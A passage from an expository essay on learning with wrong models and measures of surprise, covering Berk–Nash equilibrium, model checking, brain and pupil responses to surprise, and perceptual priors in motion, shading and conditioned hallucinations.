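|---|---|---|
| Chance of barking when the light happens to be on | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance of barking when the resident turns it on | 0.40 | 0.75 |

If the light does wake the dog, twenty evenings of this would provide about 7 bits of evidence on average, enough to turn even odds into about 150 to 1, while watching from the window would provide none, even over twenty years.

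A wrong causal story can also fit perfectly for as long as something else stays still. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from the economist Thomas Sargent, a government believes that inflation lowers unemployment, when really only inflation that the public did not expect has this effect. To put invented numbers on it, suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches the public's forecast, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. While the public forecasts 4%, the data follow the line

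unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

and the government's model fits them exactly. It predicts that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 4%. Once the public comes to forecast 6%, unemployment is back at 5%. Curiously, the mistake makes no difference to where policy settles. Esponda and Pouzo show that the equilibrium policies are the same whether or not the government understands the role of surprise.

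### When the learner chooses its own data

Agents usually act to get what they want, not to run a clean experiment, and their actions determine what data they learn from. Esponda and Pouzo extend Berk's result to this situation. They prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on what they call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the agent takes the best action given its belief, and it gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data produced by that action.

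The theorem assumes that the agent thinks its environment is stable and, in the basic version, that it cares only about its immediate payoff. It also excludes some extreme hypotheses, because a single observation can rule out a hypothesis that gave it zero probability. The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will settle.

One example formalises a story from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. A student's two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect. A bad first performance is usually followed by a better one, and a good one by a worse one, because extremes are rare. The instructor's model ignores this and attributes any change to the feedback. The instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and so criticises more, including some performances that were above average. This changes the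 data, which in turn changes the instructor's estimates, until the two are consistent. If the penalty for misrepresenting a performance is about 1.8 times its distance from the average, the instructor ends up criticising roughly 84% of performances. The instructor's forecasts are worse than they could be, but no other estimate of the effects of praise and criticism would improve them.

In another example, the agent keeps acting on conclusions that the results then contradict. A monopolist can charge a price of 2, at which it sells 34 units on average, or 10, at which it sells 2. It assumes that demand falls in a straight line, but every slope it considers possible is too shallow. While it charges 2, its best-fitting line passes exactly through 34, so it has no excess surprisal. The same line predicts sales of 10 units at the higher price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68. So the monopolist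 raises its price, sells 2 units, and learns that the lower price earned more. Neither price can last, and the only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges the high price one time in 36.

It would be natural to blame the monopolist's narrow assumptions, but an agent with a correct model can get stuck too. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider an agent who knows that an outcome has the form

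y = α + βx + noise

and who has to learn α and β while choosing x. An advertiser choosing a budget is one of their cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales are really 10 + 2x and that a campaign of size x costs x²/6. An advertiser who believes that sales are 13 + x will choose a budget of 3 and expect sales of 16. Sales do average 16. The advertiser has the right form of model and forecasts the results of its choice correctly, but it overrates the product and underrates the advertising. A budget of 6 would raise its average profit from 14.5 to 16, and it has no reason to try one.

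Kaji and colleagues prove that this is the normal outcome under two conditions. The agent's action must vary smoothly with its beliefs as it approaches certainty, and the action must respond to changes in the estimated slope that the data at the current action could not detect. For almost every pair of true values of α and β that meets these conditions, the agent's estimate of the slope converges on a wrong value with probability one. This happens because an action provides information about the slope roughly in proportion to the square of its distance from the average of past actions. As the agent's beliefs settle, its actions become more alike and provide too little further information for it to learn the true slope. An agent whose rule keeps the predicted outcome at a fixed target does not meet the second condition, and may well learn the truth.

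This result limits the claim in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) that the beliefs of a learner with a correct model concentrate on the truth in the steady state. For a correct model to lead to correct behaviour, Esponda and Pouzo also require that the hypotheses that best fit the data all agree about the actions the agent does not take. The advertiser's hypotheses do not meet this condition because they disagree about those actions.

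### How close is close enough?

If a model can forecast well without copying the process, there should be a way to state how much the two may differ. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* approaches this problem through the theory of coalgebras, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by their outputs over time in response to inputs. The paper treats the process and the model as two such systems with the same actions and observations, and considers three definitions of equivalence between them.

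The first definition compares individual states. A state of the world and a state of the model match if they give every observation the same probability and if, after any action, they have the same probabilities of moving to states that also match. The paper rejects this as too strict for action-oriented models, which need not reproduce the world's transitions. The second definition compares how Bayesian beliefs about the two systems develop, and leaves out observations. This is far too loose, because every system counts as equivalent to every other.

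The third definition, which the paper prefers, compares probability distributions over states. Two distributions match if they meet two conditions:

- They give each observation the same overall probability.
- After any action, the distributions that they turn into also match.

A model can satisfy this definition with far fewer states than the world has. The lamp may contain elaborate circuitry, but a model with two states, "red next" and "blue next", is equivalent to it. Because the conditions cover every action, the definition also distinguishes the two stories about the dog and the porch light, as long as the agent can work the switch.

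However, the lamp also shows a weakness in the definition. Take an observer who does not know which colour comes first, and so puts half their belief on "red next" and half on "blue next". The two halves swap at each flash, so the probability of red is always 0.5. A fair coin gives the same probabilities, so the lamp and the coin match under the third definition. They match because the second condition moves each distribution forward without updating it on the colour just seen, which is the observer's only clue to the lamp's rule. The match fails for an observer who knows the colour of the next flash, because the coin has no state that makes red certain. An equivalence that holds only when the observer lacks this knowledge is therefore a poor test of a model.

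The account has other limits, which the paper acknowledges. It covers only discrete probabilities, and it describes the end point at which model and process match but not how an agent might learn to reach it.

Simulations in *The Effect of Structural (mis)alignment of Temporal Generative Models on Prediction Error* (2021), a student thesis, bear on the claim that a model can be simpler than the process it represents. The simulated agents had layered models of a variable that changes at several speeds, such as temperature. Models with fewer layers than the process generally predicted better than models with the same number of layers, but only if they kept the same number of distinct combinations of states. When a layer had too few states, that layer and all those above it learned nothing. A layer with extra states could learn only if its number of states was a whole-number multiple of the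 number in the corresponding layer of a model built like the process.

### Checking and rebuilding the model

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* argues that an agent whose model is wrong in some meaningful way will be unable to lower its free energy to a satisfactory level, and will need to find a better model. The coin agent fits this description, since its surprise is 1.21 bits where it expected 0.81. But the lamp agent's surprise matches what it expected, so its free energy gives it no reason to consider the level unsatisfactory.

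Statisticians deal with this problem by model checking. They work out, often by simulation, what data the fitted model would be likely to produce, and compare that with the real data. For the coin, a count of heads is enough. A coin with a 0.75 chance of heads would produce 55 or fewer in 100 tosses only about once in 90,000 runs, so the hypothesis that the agent favours by 59,000 to 1 fails the check badly. For the lamp, counting colour changes reveals the problem, because the model predicts about 50 changes in 100 flashes and the lamp produces 99. A count of red flashes would miss it, because the lamp produces 50 in 100, exactly as the model predicts.

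A check can reveal only the kind of fault its author thought to look for. When someone runs a great many checks, even a good model will fail a few by chance. A failed check also does not show what should replace the model.

For that, the agent has to compare whole models. The paper distinguishes model selection, in which the agent chooses from a list of models prepared in advance, from structure learning, in which it adds variables to its model and removes them again. One way to decide whether an addition is worthwhile is to compare the total surprisal of the data under each model. This has a built-in penalty for needless complexity, because a more flexible model spreads its probability over more possible sequences:

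| Total surprisal of 100 observations | Alternating lamp | Evenly mixed tosses of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 103 bits | 103 bits |
| One step of memory | 12 bits | 105 bits |

Memory reduces total surprise by 91 bits on the lamp and increases it by 2 bits on the coin, so an agent that compared the two models would choose correctly both times. But someone has to propose the variable "previous colour" first, and there are endlessly many variables to try. If the lamp's colours followed a rule that depended on the flash a thousand places back, one step of memory wouldn't help. An agent that stopped there would again get 1 bit of surprise per flash, and would expect that amount.

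Neither remedy helps when the false model already fits all the data the agent collects. The advertiser's sales figures pass every check, and comparing models cannot separate two hypotheses that make the same forecasts. The advertiser needs to try a different budget, so it must value information for its own sake. Active inference allows for this through the version of expected free energy that Torresan and colleagues use, which includes novelty terms. These favour plans likely to teach the agent about its emission and transition maps, so they would give the advertiser a reason to try a budget of 6. But the novelty terms cover only the parameters already in the model. The lamp agent's only parameter is θ, which it knows almost exactly, so according to its model it has almost nothing left to learn.

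## Which kind of surprise do people and brains respond to?

After someone with no initial opinion about a coin sees a thousand heads in a row, a tail is high in both surprisal and Bayesian surprise, while another head is close to zero in both. If the person's pupils widen at the tail, a researcher can't tell whether the cause is the event's improbability or the change in the person's belief. Many experiments on surprise have this problem because the event participants think least likely is often also the one that changes their beliefs most.

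### When an experiment cannot separate two measures

The problem has no solution when two measures are what Modirshanechi and colleagues call indistinguishable, so that one always rises with the other.

Bayes factor surprise is a good example. It divides the probability that an observation would have under the agent's original prior, P₀(o), by the probability that the agent gives it now:

Bayes factor surprise = P₀(o) / P(o)

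A high value suggests that the environment has changed. But if the original prior made all K possible observations equally likely, P₀(o) is always 1/K, and

log₂(Bayes factor surprise) = surprisal − log₂ K

With two possible colours, the logarithm is always one bit less than the surprisal, so no response could show which quantity the brain computes.

To separate surprisal from the Bayes factor, an experimenter needs people whose starting expectations favour some observations over others. Suppose a child knows that bags of a certain sweet are usually 60% red and 5% green. This bag has turned out to be mostly yellow, so the child now gives red and green a probability of 0.1 each. Both colours have a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but the Bayes factor is 6 for red and 0.5 for green, because a red sweet suggests that somebody has swapped the bag for an ordinary one. Modirshanechi and colleagues list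 13 kinds of task used to study surprise, and in 11 of them the starting prediction is flat.

The choice of statistics can also create an apparent difference between measures of surprise. Surprisal and state prediction error always rank events in the same order, but a brain response that increases linearly with surprisal will follow a curve when plotted against state prediction error. A researcher who fits only straight lines will conclude that surprisal explains the response better, although both measures carry the same information. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they are the same for both measures.

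An experiment can tell surprisal and Bayesian surprise apart only if it includes events on which the two measures differ by more than the noise in the data.

### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested how well Bayesian surprise predicts where people look. Eight people watched clips of street scenes, television programmes and video games. There were 50 clips, and four people saw each one. The researchers recorded 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. They scored every location in the clips on six measures, then compared the scores where saccades landed with those at random locations.

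People preferred high-scoring locations on all six measures. Bayesian surprise did best, nearly 20% better than the runner-up, which picked out features that differed from their surroundings, and 60% better than the best measure that ignored movement. About 72% of saccades landed on locations that were more surprising than average, rising to 84% when all four viewers looked at the same place. Random saccades would probably have hit such locations less than half the time, because surprise was concentrated in a few places.

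Bayesian surprise did well partly because it adapts. A blinking light continues to stand out against a still background, but its Bayesian surprise is high only briefly.

However, the study did not compare Bayesian surprise with surprisal, because none of the other five measures was the surprisal of the same model. The one called entropy measured the variety within a small patch of a single frame. The calculation also used the beliefs of simulated detectors of simple features such as colour and motion, not the viewers' own beliefs, and these detectors had no information about football or plots. A prediction based on where the other three viewers were looking did better than any of the six measures, so low-level surprise left out some shared influence on where people look.

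Attention also does not always increase with surprise. In Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, rhesus monkeys attended more to moderately surprising events than to very predictable or very surprising ones, without any reward for doing so. Human infants and adults show the same preference, which may help learners avoid what they already know and what they cannot yet understand.

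### The P300

Most of the evidence from the brain concerns the P300, a positive change in voltage that scalp electrodes detect roughly 300 milliseconds or more after an event. It is usually larger when the event is rare.

Rogier Mars and colleagues asked how closely its size follows surprise from one trial to the next. In *Trial-by-trial fluctuations in the event-related electroencephalogram reflect dynamic changes* (2008), they asked people to respond quickly to visual stimuli, and changed the probabilities of the stimuli in each of 12 blocks. They then calculated what an observer who simply counted the stimuli would expect. After n trials, in which stimulus k had appeared c times, this observer gives k a probability of

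(c + 1) / (n + K)

where K is the number of different stimuli. With two stimuli, this is the rule that the agent watching the lamp used. The observer's surprisal explained the size of the P300 better than a measure of belief change based on the KL divergence did.

The P300 has more than one part, though, and Kolossa, Kopp and Fingscheidt (2015), in *A Computational Analysis of the Bayesian Brain*, looked for a different kind of surprise in each. They used three measures: surprisal, Bayesian surprise and postdictive surprise. Postdictive surprise, the change in the agent's forecast, compares the probabilities of the next observation, o′, before and after the current one, o:

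postdictive surprise = Σ P(o′) log [P(o′) / P(o′|o)]

It differs from Bayesian surprise because a belief can change without affecting any forecast. Someone who learns that a coin is biased, but not which way, changes their belief about the coin yet still gives heads a probability of 0.5.

Participants saw four balls drawn from an urn and had to work out which of two types of urn it was. The experimenters varied how common each type was and how clearly the balls distinguished them, using ratios of 9 to 1 and 7 to 3, which gave four conditions with 50 rounds in each.

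A simplified version shows why such a task can separate surprisal from the other two measures. Suppose nine urns in ten contain mostly red balls, the tenth contains mostly blue, and the experimenter puts each ball back after drawing it. The table gives the values for the first ball.

| First ball drawn | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise (prior first) | Postdictive surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, when balls are split 9 to 1 | 2.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.32 bits |
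| Blue, when balls are split 7 to 3 | 1.56 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.006 bits |
| Red, when balls are split 9 to 1 | 0.29 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.03 bits |

The red ball in the last row is much more probable than the blue ball above it, but it changes the participant's belief about three times as much.

Kolossa and colleagues found that Bayesian surprise best explained the P3a, an early part of the response. The P3a is strongest towards the front and top of the head, and it varied most at 356 milliseconds. Surprisal best explained the P3b, which is strongest further back and varied most at 380 milliseconds. Postdictive surprise best explained a slow wave at the back of the head at about 504 milliseconds. The P3b result agrees with that of Mars and colleagues.

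The evidence for distinguishing the P3a from the slow wave is weaker. In the table, Bayesian surprise and postdictive surprise rank the three draws in the same order, so choosing between them depends on finer differences in size. Later work also makes the division look less clear. In *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding*, a single measure of surprise, calculated separately for each participant, correlated with brain activity during both the P3a and the P3b. The paper suggests the brain may not compute surprise in one step.

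### Surprising events that should be ignored

A more direct way to separate improbability from learning is to tell people which surprising events they should learn from. O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013) did this in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update in parietal and anterior cingulate*. Their 17 participants had to look at coloured dots as quickly as possible. The dots appeared on an invisible circle around the centre of the screen. They stayed near one position for 10 to 20 trials, then moved to another, and a new colour signalled each move. A quarter of the dots were grey and could appear anywhere. Participants knew that these did not help predict later dots.

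If the circle is a clock face with twelve positions and coloured dots have always appeared at 1 o'clock, a participant gives 7 o'clock a probability of about 0.02, because they expect only grey dots there. A dot at 7 o'clock therefore has a surprisal of 5.6 bits, whatever its colour. A grey dot leaves the participant's forecast unchanged, but a blue one changes it by 3.9 bits if the participant now expects later blue dots at 7 o'clock.

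People were slower to start moving their eyes when a dot appeared in an unexpected place, whether or not it was grey, but they looked longer at a dot only when it marked a real change. They also seem to have followed the instruction to ignore grey dots. On the trial after a grey dot, their eyes took 408 milliseconds to reach the target, compared with 402 for predictable dots in general.

Brain scans showed a similar division. Surprisal was associated with activity in part of the parietal cortex that helps control eye movements, and updating with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain. A second parietal region responded to surprising dots, and updating altered its response.

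The eye-movement evidence for updating is not strong. The difference in looking time between changes and grey dots had a p-value of 0.03 in a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. O'Reilly and colleagues calculated updating from predictions of the dots' positions before and after each observation. This is closer to what Modirshanechi and colleagues call postdictive surprise than to Bayesian surprise. So the study supports a distinction between improbability and updating, but it doesn't show whether the brain tracks changes in beliefs or in forecasts.

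Matthew Nassar's group used a similar contrast to study the P300 in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*. People predicted a series of outcomes. In one condition, a surprising outcome meant that the source had moved, and in the other it was an oddball that they should ignore. The P300 was larger after surprising outcomes in both conditions, but a larger P300 went with more learning when outcomes signalled a change and less when they were oddballs. This counts against treating the P300 as a whole as a measure of how much someone updates. It may instead help people respond to a surprising event in the way the situation requires.

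### Pupils

A large pupil does not always mean a large change of belief. In O'Reilly and colleagues' study, pupils were larger soon after surprising dots, but later they were smaller when participants had to update their beliefs more. Pupils also widen for other reasons, including dim light and mental effort, though researchers can control for some of these.

Olympia Colizoli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from two tasks in which people learned which stimuli went together. Information gain, or how much the feedback changed people's predictions, helped to explain their pupil size shortly afterwards. But pupils widened with information gain in one task and narrowed with it in the other. The direction seemed to depend on whether participants became more or less uncertain during the task.

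In a 2021 study of 94 children aged six to nine, Maria Theobald and Garvin Brod reported that wider pupils went with a greater willingness to give up a false belief. Many of the children had mistaken ideas about how much water an object displaces. Children who had to predict each result before seeing it were more surprised, as measured by their pupils, and corrected more of their mistakes. Greater surprise also predicted which beliefs the children revised.

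In a 2020 study by Brod and colleagues, the pupils of children aged nine to twelve widened when their predictions were wrong, but this did not predict how well the children revised their beliefs. In a second experiment, only the children who were better at inhibiting a habitual response learned from wrong predictions. Noticing a conflict may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for correcting a belief.

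No single measure of surprise fits all the responses researchers have studied. Yet another formula, based on the gap in probability between the favourite and the winner, best fitted the surprise ratings that Macedo and colleagues collected.

| Response | Best-supported measure | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Where people look in videos | Bayesian surprise in simulated visual detectors | No comparison with the same model's surprisal |
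| Delay before an eye movement | Surprisal | Tested with predictable positions only |
| Time spent looking at a target | Change in the forecast | Small sample and a borderline result |
| P3b | Surprisal | Depends on which observer the researcher assumes |
| P3a | Bayesian surprise | Other measures also correlate with it |
| Later slow wave | Postdictive surprise | Hard to separate from Bayesian surprise |
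| Pupil size | Surprisal at first, updating later | The effect of updating changes direction between tasks |

### Whose model produces the surprise?

Each of these results depends on the observer the researchers used to calculate surprise. The counting observer in the study by Mars and colleagues weights every stimulus since the start of a block equally, so the order of recent stimuli doesn't affect it, but people's brains respond as though order matters.

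Kolossa, Fingscheidt and colleagues (2013), in *A Model-Based Approach to Trial-By-Trial P300 Amplitude Fluctuations*, showed 16 people a red or blue rectangle every 1.5 seconds, in 12 blocks of 192 trials, and told them the order was random. The colours were equally common in half of the blocks, and one colour appeared 70% of the time in the others. The counting observer explained the P300 less well than an observer whose forecast combined a long-term record of how common each colour was, a short-term record that faded quickly, and an expectation that patterns of alternation would continue.

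In 2016, Florent Meyniel, Maxime Maheu and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a simpler explanation, in which people estimate transition probabilities even when the sequence is random. In their model, people rely mainly on recent trials because they assume that these probabilities can change. The model reproduced earlier findings on response times, the P300 and people's judgements of what looks random.

A short sequence shows how this model differs from counting. Suppose the two observers in the table below have each seen red, blue, red, blue, red. Both start with a flat prior and forget nothing.

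| Next colour | Surprisal for an observer who counts colours | Surprisal for an observer who counts transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.81 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Blue | 1.22 bits | 0.42 bits |

The first observer has seen more reds than blues, so it finds blue more surprising. The second has seen red lead to blue twice and never to red, so it finds another red more surprising. If people respond more strongly to red, the experimenter has evidence that they form expectations like the second observer, even if the colours came from a random number generator.

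To fit such a model, researchers give it the exact sequence of stimuli that a participant saw. They choose a rate of forgetting for the observer, calculate the surprisal of each stimulus, and measure how well the surprisals predict the participant's responses. They repeat this with other rates of forgetting and other kinds of observer, and penalise models with more adjustable parameters. This comparison identifies only the best of the models tested, so an untested model could still predict the responses better.

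There are several rival explanations. The 2013 model from Kolossa and colleagues produces similar effects of recent order by tracking colours and alternations, without learning transitions. People may also respond quickly to a repeated stimulus because they have just pressed the same button. Fast forgetting could come from a limited memory instead of a belief that the world changes.

In 2019, Heilbron and Meyniel addressed the question about memory by asking people how confident they were in their estimates. In one task, the two transition probabilities always changed together. When people noticed evidence that one had changed, they also became less confident about the other. Forgetting alone would not cause this, so people can represent change. However, the sequences in that study really did change, so the result does not settle what people assume about random sequences.

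Touch gives similar results. In *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning*, Gijsen, Grundei and colleagues (2021) recorded brain activity while people felt sequences in which one stimulus repeated for a while and then gave way to another. A model observer that learned transition probabilities from a limited stretch of the recent past fitted the recordings best. Confidence-corrected surprise best explained the early responses, and Bayesian surprise explained the later ones.

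People also differ in ways that affect these calculations. In *Tracking the Time Course of Bayesian Inference With Event-Related Potentials*, 19 participants had a large surprise response when a cue pointed to the wrong place and seven had a small one, though all did the same task. In the urn experiment, Kolossa and colleagues allowed for the possibility that each participant distorted probabilities, for example by treating a rare event as less rare than it was. They estimated the distortion from the person's choices of urn and used it to predict the person's brain responses. This version predicted all three parts of the response better than an ideal observer or an observer with the average person's distortion.

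Even the way someone forms a prediction can change how their brain responds when the prediction is wrong. In one experiment, stimuli that broke a run of repetitions produced a larger P300, as usual. But when participants had stated what they expected, stimuli that contradicted their prediction produced a smaller P300. An experimenter who knew only the true probabilities of the stimuli could not have predicted this.

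### Expectation or adaptation?

Neurons that have just responded to a stimulus tend to respond less when it comes again, which is called adaptation. In a series of identical low tones with an occasional high one, the neurons that prefer low tones are adapted and those that prefer high tones are not. The high tone would therefore get a stronger response even if the brain expected nothing. Many researchers interpret a strong response to a rare stimulus as a prediction error, a sign that the brain expected something else, but adaptation is a simpler explanation.

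Experimenters can separate adaptation from violated expectation by making a change predictable. Suppose an animal repeatedly sees three horizontal patterns followed by a vertical one. It comes to expect the vertical pattern, even though that pattern differs from the ones before it. The experimenter then shows four horizontal patterns in a row. The fourth is unexpected, but neurons that prefer horizontal patterns have already adapted. Adaptation could explain a response to the vertical pattern, but a stronger response to the fourth horizontal one would be evidence of a violated expectation.

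In work reported in 2024, Jacob Westerberg, Alexander Maier, André Bastos and colleagues used this design in mice and monkeys while recording the firing of neurons in many areas of the cortex at once. Neurons throughout the visual areas responded to the expected change of pattern. The unexpected repetition had little effect in the early visual areas and produced a clear response only in higher ones. These results suggest that much of what looks like prediction error in early visual cortex is adaptation.

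Another study from 2024 points the other way. Shohei Furutachi, Sonja Hofer and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual corridor with patterns on its walls, then occasionally showed an unexpected pattern. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes, responded more strongly to it. The increase was greatest in the neurons most selective for the pattern that appeared, so it was not a general response to surprise. The increase also depended on input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and on one type of inhibitory cell. Simple fatigue in the neurons would not explain that dependence.

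In the corridor study, mice could use their position and running to predict what they would see next, whereas the animals in the other study watched a sequence that did not depend on their movements. Early visual cortex may signal violations of expectations based on position and movement, but not of those based on the sequence alone. Testing this would require giving the same animals both kinds of expectation, using the same patterns.

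*Rapid computation of high-level visual surprise* used cues to make people expect particular pictures. The same picture could be expected after one cue and unexpected after another, so adaptation to the picture would not explain a difference in response. The researchers fed the expected and actual pictures into an artificial neural network trained to recognise images, and measured how far apart they were in an early layer, which represents simple features, and in a late layer, which represents more complex ones. Scalp electrodes at the back of the head recorded responses that varied with the distance in the late layer. This suggests that the visual system predicts what kind of thing will appear, and not only its edges and colours. But scalp electrodes cannot show whether the signal began in early visual cortex or arrived there from higher areas.

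That study measured surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual observation, not as surprisal. Two pictures could be equally improbable after a cue, yet one might look much more like the expected picture. Modirshanechi and colleagues classify this distance as an observation mismatch, not a probabilistic measure. The evidence that visual responses depend on expectation is therefore not yet evidence that neurons in the visual cortex compute the negative logarithm of a probability.

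## Perception and learning when the model is wrong

When a prediction fails, the brain has to weight the error before it can change what a person perceives or believes. The right weight depends on how reliable the signal is and how good the prediction was, and an agent can misjudge both.

Suppose a gardener expects a greenhouse to be at 20 °C. The true temperature is usually within a degree or so of that, so the gardener's prior has a variance of 1. The thermometer is poor. Its readings are typically about 3 degrees out, which is a noise variance of 9. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, Bayes' theorem reduces to a simple rule:

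estimate = prior mean + gain × (reading − prior mean)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The gain, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on the two precisions, or inverse variances:

gain = precision of reading / (precision of reading + precision of prior)

The thermometer's precision is 1/9 and the prior's is 1, so the gain is 0.1. If the thermometer reads 26 °C, the gardener should conclude that the greenhouse is at 20.6 °C. A gardener who wrongly assumes the noise variance is 1 uses a gain of 0.5 and concludes that it is at 23 °C.

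Over many days, the mean squared error of the estimate is

(1 − gain)² × 1 + gain² × 9

The first part comes from real temperature changes that the gardener fails to follow, and the second comes from thermometer noise that gets into the estimate. The average squared gap remaining between the reading and the estimate is (1 − gain)² × 10.

| | Gain | Squared gap between estimate and reading | Squared gap between estimate and true temperature |
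|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the thermometer | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Knows how noisy it is | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Takes the noise variance to be 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Believes every reading | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The gardener who trusts the thermometer too much has far less prediction error than the one who knows how noisy it is, but is further from the true temperature. Ignoring the thermometer would give this gardener a more accurate estimate. Supporters of predictive processing could correctly reply that the brain reduces precision-weighted errors, not raw ones, and counts departures from the prior as errors too. But this doesn't help the gardener, because 23 °C is the estimate that minimises free energy under the assumed noise variance of 1.

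A gardener who sets both variances at 1 might notice that something is wrong, because they expect squared prediction errors to average 2 and the actual average is 10. A gardener who sets both at 5 also uses a gain of 0.5 but expects an average of exactly 10, so they can never discover from one reading a day that their model is wrong. Two independent readings on the same day would help, because their squared difference should average 10 under this model but would actually average 18.

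### Slow motion

A wrong estimate does not always come from a wrong model. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, argued that many illusions of motion are the best guesses available to a visual system that has noisy measurements and expects most things to move slowly. Their prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so the rule for a single direction of motion becomes

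perceived speed = gain × measured speed

When contrast is low, measurements are less reliable, so the gain falls and things should seem to move more slowly. As an invented example, suppose the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1 in clear air and 1 in fog. Something moving at 2 units a second will seem to move at about 1.8 in clear air and 1 in fog. People do judge faint patterns to be slower than bold ones, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers speed up in fog.

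The same prior also affects the direction in which things seem to move. Someone who sees only a small part of a moving edge can tell how fast it moves at right angles to itself, but not whether it is also sliding along its length, so the visual system has to combine measurements from several edges to work out how the whole object is moving. When a thin, faint rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move diagonally. If the rhombus is fat or has strong contrast, they see its true direction. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, and when they are also faint, the visual system measures their movement imprecisely. A slow diagonal movement then fits the measurements almost as well as the faster horizontal one, and the prior favours the slower. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of faint rhombuses from thin to fat, and their model reproduced the gradual change in the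 direction people reported.

They admitted that they had no direct evidence for the prior, either from first principles or from measurements. They also set the model's one free parameter, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior, by hand for each experiment. The simplest version of the model did not fit the exact relationship between contrast and apparent speed. The fit improved when other researchers measured, in a separate task, how strong different contrasts looked to each person and used those values instead of the physical contrast.

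If most things in a scene move slowly, a prior that favours slow speeds reduces the average error, even though it produces illusions in unusual cases. Driving fast in fog is one such case, because almost everything around the car moves quickly across the driver's view. The prior may suit most scenes the driver has seen and still be badly wrong on a motorway.

### Teaching people a different sun

A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a dent. Both impressions make sense if the light comes from above. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, tested whether people could learn to assume a different light direction. Participants looked at shaded discs with one eye and could also touch them through a device that simulated solid shapes. The experimenters chose the shapes to fit a light 30 degrees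 away from the direction each person had originally assumed. After this training, when participants judged the discs by sight alone, their assumed light direction had shifted towards the new one. The shift also affected how light or dark a different object looked, one they had not trained on, so they had learned more than a response to particular discs.

Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, tested what makes the visual system revise such an assumption by comparing three kinds of training. In two of them, people saw the discs with one eye and then touched them. One of these two groups also saw the discs in stereo, through glasses that gave each eye a slightly different view, so the true shape was visible from the start. This group learned much less, although it had more information. Its assumed light direction differed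 significantly from its starting point only in the last test on the second day, while the other group's had changed by the first test.

The experimenters then showed a third group stereo views without touch, only at the times when the first group would have been touching a disc. This group learned as well as the first, so touch was not essential. Adams and colleagues conclude that people learn fastest when they first see the wrong shape and then have to change their minds, which they call an "oops" factor. They compare the second group's result to blocking, in which an animal learns nothing about a light because a tone already predicts a puff of air.

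The second group's assumption about the light was as wrong as the first group's. But they could still see the right shape from the stereo view, so the assumption caused no mistakes and they mostly kept it. An agent with several sources of information can keep a false belief for a long time if the other sources prevent it from causing mistakes.

The new assumption about the light was still measurable in the laboratory days later, although participants had spent the time between sessions in ordinary surroundings, where the light presumably came mostly from overhead. Adams and colleagues infer that people had learned a separate assumption for the laboratory. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, Champion and Adams (2007) also found that training changed the assumed light when people judged shapes but not when they searched for an odd disc among others.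 A single "light-from-above prior" may therefore be too simple a description.

### Hearing a tone that is not there

Someone with a strong enough prior might perceive something that is not there. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tried to produce such experiences in 59 people. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness but heard none, 15 heard voices daily but had no diagnosed illness, and 15 had neither. Participants pressed a button to report whether they heard a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. At first, a barely audible tone usually accompanied the checkerboard. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the experimenters made the tones quieter and left them out more often.

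People in every group sometimes reported a tone when there was none. Those who heard voices in daily life made this error more often and with more confidence, whether or not they had an illness. The groups detected threshold tones about equally well and differed only when the tone was absent or very faint.

Powers and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person's answers, in which a parameter, ν, sets the weight of the prior relative to the evidence. When ν is 1, they count equally. Suppose that someone who sees the checkerboard expects a tone with a probability of 0.8, but would put the probability at 0.1 from the sound alone. In a simple weighted average, a person with a ν of 1 would arrive at 0.45 and a person with a ν of 3 at 0.63, so only the second would think a tone more likely than not. The voice-hearers had higher values of ν, again regardless of diagnosis.

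That result is partly circular, because the researchers estimated ν from the same yes-or-no answers, so people who report more tones that weren't played will tend to get a higher value. A participant could also say yes without hearing anything. Brain scans give better evidence that people heard something. Regions that responded to real tones were more active when participants reported a tone that wasn't played than when they correctly reported no tone.

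A much larger study has since found the same pattern in the general population, but the effects were small. In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested 447 people online after preregistering their predictions. People who were more prone to hallucinations more often reported hearing tones that weren't played, and they relied more on their priors. A one-standard-deviation difference in proneness went with a difference of only about an eighth of a standard deviation in ν. More anxious people relied less on their priors, even though anxiety and hallucination-proneness tend to go together.

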